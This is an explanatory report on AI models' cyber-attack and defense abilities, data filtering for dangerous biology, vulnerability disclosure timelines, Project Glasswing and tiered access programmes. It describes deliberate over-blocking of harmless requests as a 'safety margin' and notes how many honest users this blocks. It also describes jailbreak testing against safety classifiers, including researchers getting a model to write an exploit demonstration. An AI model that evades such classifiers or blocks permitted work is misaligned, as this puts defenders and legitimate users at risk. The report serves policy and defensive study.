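Carlini and colleagues gave a similar account of Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for exploitation, and that its exploit skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at writing patches. If a model can reach that level of exploit skill without targeted training, leaving out such training will not reliably keep a model below it.

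Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found little difference between the two models. The institute ran early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks, and Anthropic published the results:

- **The Last Ones**, a company network: Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- **Doing Life**, a similar network with basic defenses, such as antivirus software on every machine: Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
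- **Cooling Tower**, an industrial control system: Opus 5 did not complete the attack, but on average it got further than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they have access. The simulations gave the models a starting point and a goal, and nobody responded to the alerts the models set off, so a network with a well-staffed security team would be harder to attack.

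The weaknesses in these simulations are outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker needs planning and persistence to use them, but usually doesn't need to write a difficult new exploit for a browser. This may be why the gap nearly disappeared. For the same reason, making a model weak only at writing new exploits gives the least protection to organizations with old, poorly maintained systems, and these organizations already have the most trouble defending themselves.

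None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, which would require two copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained on cyber tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably differ in many other ways, and the price difference suggests that Mythos 5 is larger. A small model would be cheap to train twice, but Sonnet 5's results suggest that it might not be able to write difficult exploits with or without the cyber training. A useful experiment would therefore need models near the frontier, which would be expensive to train.

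### The gap in later models

At first the gap between the Opus and Mythos models widened. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits in 410 ExploitBench runs, 245 in 250 Firefox trials and 17 on the OSS-Fuzz targets. Opus 5 had produced 99, 131 and 4 respectively.

On September 22, 60 days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the difference that had made Opus 5 look safer was gone. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. However, the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

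Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, or the skill may have come from general improvements again. If Anthropic trained the skill deliberately, the gap between attack and defense had depended on a choice that any developer can reverse in its next model. If the skill came from general improvements, leaving cyber tasks out of training had only delayed it. Either way, users could not count on the next model having the same weakness.

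Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic did not try to make the public model worse at attack, which leaves the company free to make the underlying model as capable as it can.

Results from earlier models also suggest that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them closes as models improve. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the original Firefox flaws but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. On ExploitBench, Anthropic found that every language model it tested could trigger the given vulnerabilities, but only models since Opus 4.6 made progress on the next steps toward an exploit. Because an exploit requires several steps to succeed in a row, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. For a ten-step exploit, a model that completes each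 step with a probability of 70% succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that completes each with a probability of 95% succeeds about 60% of the time.

Defenders can benefit while a gap lasts. Between July and September, programmers could use Opus 5 to check their source code, while writing exploits remained harder for anyone without a better model. But programmers had to fix the flaws they found before the next model was released, so their advantage came largely from timing.

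### Leaving dangerous biology out of the data

Biology gives developers more to remove, because a person who wants to misuse it needs a good deal of specialized knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. The filter worked in stages:

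1. Software searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology.
2. Documents with enough of these terms went to a small language model, which judged whether they really contained dangerous knowledge.
3. The researchers removed the documents it flagged and trained the main model on the rest.

The search for terms is fast, but it may flag a hospital leaflet that mentions the same virus as a dangerous laboratory protocol. The small model is better at telling the two apart. It is slower, but it reads only a fraction of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

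The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, while their general abilities showed no decline. The researchers also found that on some multiple-choice questions, a model can often pick the right answer from its wording alone, so they also used a harder set without those shortcuts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even when filtering worked, the model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes documents from the training data, but it doesn't make the model worse at reading them later. It therefore protects most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

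*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model was already fairly weak on these subjects, so it is hard to say how the method would work on a much stronger one.

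Evo 2, which the Arc Institute developed with several partners and released in 2025, is an example from outside language models. The developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA instead of text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. They kept the genomes of bacteria-infecting viruses, which researchers study as a possible alternative to antibiotics.

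As intended, Evo 2 predicted sequences from the excluded kinds of virus poorly and did about as well as chance at judging how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses. It remained good at other tasks, such as telling harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

Filtering also hurts vaccine researchers, who would like to predict how human viruses will mutate. Under the equal-access test, a filtered model favors defense only if attackers lose more than defenders do. This is plausible when the attacker has little training and would have relied on the model for most of their knowledge. A vaccine laboratory can manage without the model more easily because it has its own experts and data. A government weapons program can too, so filtering would hinder it less.

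### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filters make mistakes, and a document that slips through can teach the model what the developer wanted to leave out. A stricter filter catches more of these documents but also removes more harmless ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by controlling where a model stores what it learns:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject.
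2. When the model learns from a document labeled as belonging to that subject, training changes only the reserved parameters.
3. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they contained.

Training a model to store knowledge of a subject in reserved parameters, which the developer then deletes, can work even when some documents on that subject are unlabeled. Once the reserved parameters have begun to handle the subject, the model tends to use them for the unlabeled documents too, so deleting them removes much of what it learned from those documents. If the developer filtered the training data instead, the model would learn from every document the filter missed.

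Shilov and colleagues tested the method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. The model had 254 million parameters, far fewer than models in serious use, and ordinary biology stood in for dangerous knowledge. It is uncertain whether the method would work as well at full scale.

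A developer could also keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact and give it to vetted researchers, so one training run would produce both a public model and a more knowledgeable restricted one. Vaccine researchers could then get the help that filtering would remove, but the developer would have to decide who qualifies, which is a matter of access control rather than model design.

Another way to keep more useful knowledge is to filter smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed only the tokens (words or parts of words) related to the unwanted subject, rather than whole documents that contained them. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology.

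Filtering tokens weakened medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but damaged other knowledge less. It also worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This trend is encouraging for developers of bigger models, although the largest model in the study had only 1.8 billion parameters.

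Once a model's parameters are public, these limits can delay people who want to restore the missing knowledge, but they can't permanently stop those with enough data, skill and computing power.

### Why knowledge is easier to leave out than a skill

A specific fact may appear in so few documents that filtering the training data could keep a model from learning it. If a laboratory detail appears in 500 documents out of billions and a filter catches 99% of them, only five remain. The model also can't easily infer the detail from the rest of the training data, much as someone good at arithmetic can't work out a stranger's phone number.

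Writing an exploit depends much more on general skills. A model has to understand how a program uses memory, predict how it will handle unusual input, and revise its attempts based on error messages. Programmers use the same skills to debug their own code, and almost every programming document gives the model some practice at them. A developer could not filter out the documents that teach these skills without making the model bad at programming. The model would also get worse at defense, because a model that can't tell how a flaw works is unlikely to write a good patch for it.

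Filtering documents about attacks out of the training data would have a similar problem. Much of the public writing on exploits comes from people who defend systems and want others to learn from past mistakes. A model that had never read it might be worse at recognizing an insecure design but still able to work out many of the same attacks.

Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how quickly a model can get feedback. A computer can run an attempted exploit in seconds and show the model what went wrong, so the model can often make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. A biological experiment may take weeks and needs a laboratory, materials and trained people, so a model usually has no quick way to discover a biological detail it doesn't know.

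Expert tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that current models' help with biology still depends heavily on published work. Anthropic reports that the model reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. Both specialists and generalists said it did not supply ideas they lacked. Filtering the relevant publications out of such a model's training data should therefore remove much of the help it can give. Later models may be able to reconstruct more of the filtered material if they become good at original biological research.

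The fields differ in degree. Some cyberattacks depend on obscure details of a particular device, which a developer might be able to filter out, while some biological work depends on general skills, such as planning experiments and interpreting unexpected results, that a filter won't remove. Developers can therefore expect filtering to help most where harm depends on a small body of specialized knowledge that few legitimate users need, and least where the dangerous task uses the same reasoning as ordinary work.

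## Vulnerability disclosure: when a fix also informs attackers

Developers can't yet reliably train a model to fix software without also making it better at attacking software, so how people handle the vulnerabilities it finds matters a lot. A patch protects those who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against those who haven't. Researchers have argued since at least 2004 about whether looking for flaws makes software safer on balance.

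### From discovery to installation

A serious flaw in widely used software usually goes through seven steps:

1. **Discovery.** A researcher, a company or an AI system finds the flaw.
2. **Private report.** The finder tells the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.
3. **Triage.** The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is.
4. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date.
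5. **Patch.** The maintainers write and test a fix. They may share it early with companies that distribute the program or run it for many customers.
6. **Public notice.** The maintainers release the patch with a warning, usually under a number from CVE, a public catalog of known flaws.
7. **Installation.** Users update their systems over the following days, months or years.

Much of vulnerability disclosure depends on a few people and informal agreements. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who handle reports of flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team reaches a verdict. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private reporting form has no field for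 a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the person who found the flaw must agree on one themselves.

The maintainers also have to decide how many outsiders to include in an embargo. Suppose 20 hosting companies run 40% of the affected servers. If they install the patch early, those servers are safe before attackers hear of the flaw. But if each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

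### Secrecy, publication and deadlines

Supporters of non-disclosure want whoever finds a flaw to tell nobody, or only the maintainers, so that attackers don't learn about it from the disclosure. But attackers may already know about the flaw, and maintainers who face no publicity may never fix it. Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish all the details immediately. Users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, and the maintainers have a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly. But attackers also get the details before a patch exists.

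Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it once there is a patch or a deadline has passed. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, revised in 2018, covers how companies should receive reports and publish warnings, but it specifies no deadlines; those come from finders' own policies. Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, describes the usual convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

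Anthropic had followed this convention, but in November it announced shorter periods. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the changes, which apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027:

| Period | Current policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
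| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before involving an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A short deadline pressures slow maintainers, but it can hurt users if the maintainers can't meet it. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. The company also plans to agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

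### What a patch reveals

A patch changes the part of the program that contained the flaw, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one knows where to look. In open-source projects, the change is often public before most users receive an update. Comparing compiled programs takes more skill, but attackers do it too. A zero-knowledge proof like Google's can hide the details of a flaw only until the patch comes out.

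In July 2026 the developers of WordPress, which many websites run on, fixed two flaws that together let a stranger take over a site. The security company Imunify360 treated the public code change as an emergency, because attackers could use it to work out the flaws. Attacks began less than two days after the patch, according to Searchlight Cyber, the company that had found the flaws. It had told its customers about them more than two days before the public notice, so they could protect themselves first.

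The number of systems an attack can reach depends on how quickly it appears and how quickly users install the patch. Suppose that half of the remaining systems get the patch every 10 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

2^(−*t*/10).

| Attack appears on | Systems still exposed | Average time open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 93% | 13.5 days |
| Day 5 | 71% | 10.2 days |
| Day 30 | 12.5% | 1.8 days |

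The last column is an average over all systems, including those whose owners installed the patch in time. If AI brings the first attack forward from day 30 to day 1, defenders would have to halve the number of unpatched systems every 8 hours instead of every 10 days to still have only 12.5% of systems exposed when the attack appears.

Even a small exposed share can include many computers. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used 59 days later. At the rate in the example, under 2% of systems would still have been exposed, but WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Real patching also slows down more than the formula suggests, because some owners never install the update.

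### The dispute over looking for flaws

If many users lose the race that a patch starts, it might be better not to look for flaws at all. Eric Rescorla made this case in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). In simplified form, finding and publishing a flaw reduces harm only if

*p* × *S* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found it, *S* is the damage they would have done while nobody else knew about it, and *D* is the damage they do to unpatched systems after publication. If *S* is 100 and *D* is 20, for example, *p* has to be above 20%.

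Rescorla thought *p* was probably small. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, two people searching it separately will rarely find the same one, and removing a few will do little to reduce the total. If the flaws were running out, one would expect researchers to discover fewer of them as the software aged, but Rescorla found no clear evidence of this in records for four operating systems.

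Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found such evidence in seven and a half years of data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. The paper separated flaws already in the earliest version it covered from those in newer code. Reports of the older flaws became significantly less frequent over time, although the median one had survived for at least 2.6 years. Less careful projects may not see the same decline. The decline also did not mean that OpenBSD was nearly free of flaws, since Mythos Preview found one in 2026 that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

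Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often people find the same flaw independently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 secret flaws for which a private group held exploits, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the OpenSSL library, and found that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

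The difference probably comes largely from the data. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed any that another attacker kept secret. Herr and colleagues looked at popular projects that many researchers were searching at the same time, often for rewards. Even the lower rate matters in software that people use for a long time, because at 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within ten years is about 44%.

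For an embargo, the chance of rediscovery over a few weeks matters more. The table is based on a steady chance of rediscovery through the year, and its last row is invented.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 20% (upper estimate of Herr and colleagues) | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 80% (much more frequent rediscovery) | 33% | 12% |

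A 90-day embargo was fairly safe at the rediscovery rates from 2017, but Anthropic no longer thinks it is. It reports that rediscovery has become more frequent as models have improved, and this is its main reason for the shorter deadlines. It gives no figure, so readers can't compare the new rate with the old ones.

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had presumably found them or changed the code for another reason. These cases show that rediscovery happens but not how common it is.

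Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the increase suggests that Claude models often find the same flaw more than once. An attacker's copy of a similar model might find it too. VulnCheck interprets the increase as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but under Anthropic's definition it is not direct evidence of that.

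If AI is making rediscovery more common, finders have a good reason to shorten embargoes. Rescorla's argument also weakens, because leaving a flaw alone is less likely to keep it from attackers. But *D* may be rising as well, since AI can help attackers turn a published patch into an exploit sooner. Installing patches faster is the main way to keep *D* down.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic's scans of open-source software for Project Glasswing have found flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. Models have improved quickly at this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's public dashboard gives these totals for the year to November 2, 2026:

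| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the reported flaws without having the firms confirm them first, so some may be false alarms. The totals leave out flaws that Glasswing's partner companies have found in their own products.

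The first bottleneck is human review. Outside firms have examined only 17% of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic has not yet reported many of those they confirmed. The second bottleneck is patching. In May, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

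Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and in May some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average (Anthropic). The company said it was probably overlooking some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them, but it still described the backlog, which its own reports were adding to, as a problem.

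Some outside experts doubt that the findings are as important as Anthropic suggests. VulnCheck counts 442 CVE entries credited to the company and has evidence of exploitation for only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Those reports had not gone through human review, so they are weak evidence about the 6,009 confirmed flaws. But attackers may be unable to reach even a real bug, and maintainers can often judge this better than outside reviewers. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% (Garrity).

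The low number of attacks may mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that private reporting gave users enough time to install the patches. Most of the flaws are still secret, so the 442 may not be typical. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge its claims. Anthropic can't safely publish details of unpatched flaws, so the backlog also delays independent checking.

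In June about 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped the Linux Foundation set up Akrites to deal with the volume of reports. It gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). This should save maintainers from negotiating separately with every finder, but someone still has to write the patches.

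### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname for two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. People had known about one of them since a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix repeatedly stalled because the PHP team disagreed about how to do it, some of the options would have broken other software, and nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw.

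The two flaws first drew serious attention in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies (Greig). The people who reported the flaw from the 2024 audit showed that it could be exploited on a common server setup. AI seems to have helped more by showing how serious this flaw was than by discovering it.

The PHP security team planned to release the patches on Thursday, October 22. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the embargo failed two days earlier, when an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video appeared online. The post and video were soon deleted, but copies of the post had already spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release to Wednesday and told users to prepare, reserving the right to publish sooner if more details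 emerged or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the language's developers, accused the software supplier Chainguard of breaking the embargo too (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard had shipped fixes to its customers before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. A company that ships a fix early protects its own customers, but it may show attackers where to look before everyone else has the fix.

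The leak alerted defenders but gave them poor instructions. Daubois writes that the rumors correctly conveyed how serious the flaws were but got most of the details wrong. People kept sharing a single settings change as the fix, while nobody mentioned the real temporary measure. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig).

Attackers tried to use the flaws both before and after the leak, but it is unclear how many servers they took over. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches came out. If so, at least one outsider knew about a flaw before the public leak, either through another leak or by finding it independently. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, saw early attempts on the morning of the release. A November 4 headline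 in Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is weak evidence of the scale.

At the patching rate in the earlier example, 71% of servers would still have been exposed on day 5. The publicity probably made owners patch much faster than that. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. Most flaws get far less attention, so their patches are likely to spread more slowly.

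On November 19, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### When a hurried update breaks the system

An update can take down the system it is meant to protect. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 and disrupted airports around the world. That update changed how the software detected threats rather than patching a vulnerability, but it shows what can happen when a mistake reaches every customer at once.

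The response to Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in computer processors, is a closer comparison. The embargo on disclosing the flaws was due to end on January 9, 2018, but it broke almost a week early. Microsoft then had to pause its patch for some computers with AMD processors because the patch stopped them from starting. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing its update because it was causing unexpected restarts.

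Waiting to install a patch lets an operator learn from other people's problems with it. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues weighed the risk of a bad patch against the risk of an attack, and found that the best times to install were around 10 and 30 days after release. Attacks usually took longer to appear then. In July 2026, waiting 10 days would have left a WordPress site exposed for more than eight days after attacks began.

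Operators can reduce the risks of both an attack and an outage by updating a few machines first, watching them for problems and keeping a quick way to restore the old version. A large cloud company can do this within hours. A hospital may have only one copy of a system and no safe time to restart it, so it has to choose between the two risks with much less information.

### When finding flaws favors defenders

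If attackers and defenders have the same model, finding a flaw helps defenders most when they can fix it and install the fix before attackers can use it. Companies that run their own code are best placed to do this. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A company that runs its program only on its own servers can also install the patch everywhere without publishing it.

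Over a longer period, the number of flaws left in the software also has to fall. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and its programmers add 10 more each month. If they fix 25 a month, none will be left after 20 months. If they can fix only 5, the total grows by 5 a month, even if a model finds all 300 on the first day. Finding flaws faster than people can fix them mainly produces a longer list of unfixed flaws to keep from attackers.

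Developers can also underestimate how many flaws remain. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. Months later, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results. A clean scan therefore mostly shows that any remaining flaws are hard for the current model to find, and an attacker may soon have a better model.

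Checking new code before release avoids the race. Carlini and colleagues expect this to give defenders the advantage eventually, after a transition that may be rough. They compare AI models to fuzzers, the testing tools that OSS-Fuzz runs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to protect important software. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because current models can write exploits as well as find the crashes that fuzzers are limited to.

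Disclosure does little to help people whose devices no longer receive updates. When a researcher publishes a flaw in an old medical scanner whose manufacturer has closed, the hospital can disconnect the scanner, restrict which computers can reach it or buy a new one. If it can't do any of these, the disclosure leaves it worse off, unless attackers already knew about the flaw.

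## Access and timing: advantages that come from outside the model

Defenders who get a strong model before attackers do can fix flaws that few other people can find. Such early access is the main alternative to a built-in asymmetry. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities take much the same skill, so the aim is to control who has that skill and when. The equal-access test can't detect the resulting advantage, which exists only while access is unequal. The advantage may be large, but it ends when attackers get a model good enough for their purposes.

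### Promoting, managing and denying access

Differential access takes three forms, and the stricter ones suit more dangerous capabilities.

The most open approach is to promote access. The developer lets anyone use the model, and may publish its parameters, but also encourages defenders to adopt it, for example through subsidies or early trials. This makes sense when the model adds little to what attackers already have.

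Under managed access, applicants have to show who they are and what they will use the model for. The developer can then give different users access to different functions and monitor their use. It may favor software suppliers and security firms, because their work protects many other organizations. Checking applicants and monitoring users takes a lot of administrative work, which limits how many defenders can join.

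The strictest way to restrict access is to deny it by default. Only a few selected defenders get the model, or in the extreme case only the developer and the government. Others can still benefit indirectly if, for instance, a government agency uses the model to test hospitals' networks by imitating a skilled state attacker.

The choice also depends on how capable the defenders are. Developers have good reason to give the most dangerous capabilities to organizations that can keep them secure and use them well, but many essential services can do neither. A water company with two IT staff gains little from being allowed to apply for a model. It needs people who can run the model and fix the problems it finds. In October 2026 Anthropic started a program that provides the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks with models, on-site engineers and threat research.

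### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

Project Glasswing began near the strict end. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026, including large technology, security and financial firms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries.

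On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, as are the later 5.2 versions. A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow." When Fable's safety classifiers detect a potentially dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

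Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. This is somewhat overstated, since Opus 4.8 wrote some full Firefox exploits with its safeguards off, but it is much weaker than Mythos 5.

Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive skill when the classifiers blocked requests outright, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Separately, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

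Part of this protection comes from blocking harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a user who slips slightly past the classifier usually reaches only something unlikely to be harmful. This mostly affects honest users because there are far more of them. If one request in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier blocks 5% of the others, it blocks about 50 honest requests for each malicious request it receives.

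Access rules can also change suddenly. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended access to both for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic investigated and found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

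The government restored some US organizations' access to Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, waited longer. If Anthropic's account is right, defenders lost access to the strongest model for at least two weeks because of help that attackers could have got elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless coding requests than before.

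In October Anthropic moved further toward managed access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include its most capable models and new ones as they appear. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, says the expansion merged Glasswing with an earlier verification program. Higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter identity checks and security. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 through this program, a similar one for life sciences, and Claude Security, which gives users only findings. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so the barrier to access is approval rather than price.

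### OpenAI's Trusted Access and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's version began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Even vetted users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests. OpenAI also promoted access by committing $10 million in credits for teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. Participants have included US Bank and the security firm Zscaler. OpenAI also let American and British government institutes evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next specialized model.

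OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate system that screens security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialized tasks, including exploit development.

A test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together, shows how much the second step matters. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users. Removing the outside screening made almost no difference because the model had also learned to refuse. OpenAI chose high-risk requests, so the results don't show how often the model refuses Blue users in everyday work.

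Red users mainly get a model that is more willing to help, and it is less clear that the model is more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench with the usual step limit and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The two models resemble Fable and Mythos in this respect, although OpenAI produced the difference partly through training.

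GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the model received this rating because, with suitable tools, it can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits across multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of the files that hold the model's parameters. Encryption and isolation help protect defenders' head start, because anyone who stole the parameters could use the model without approval.

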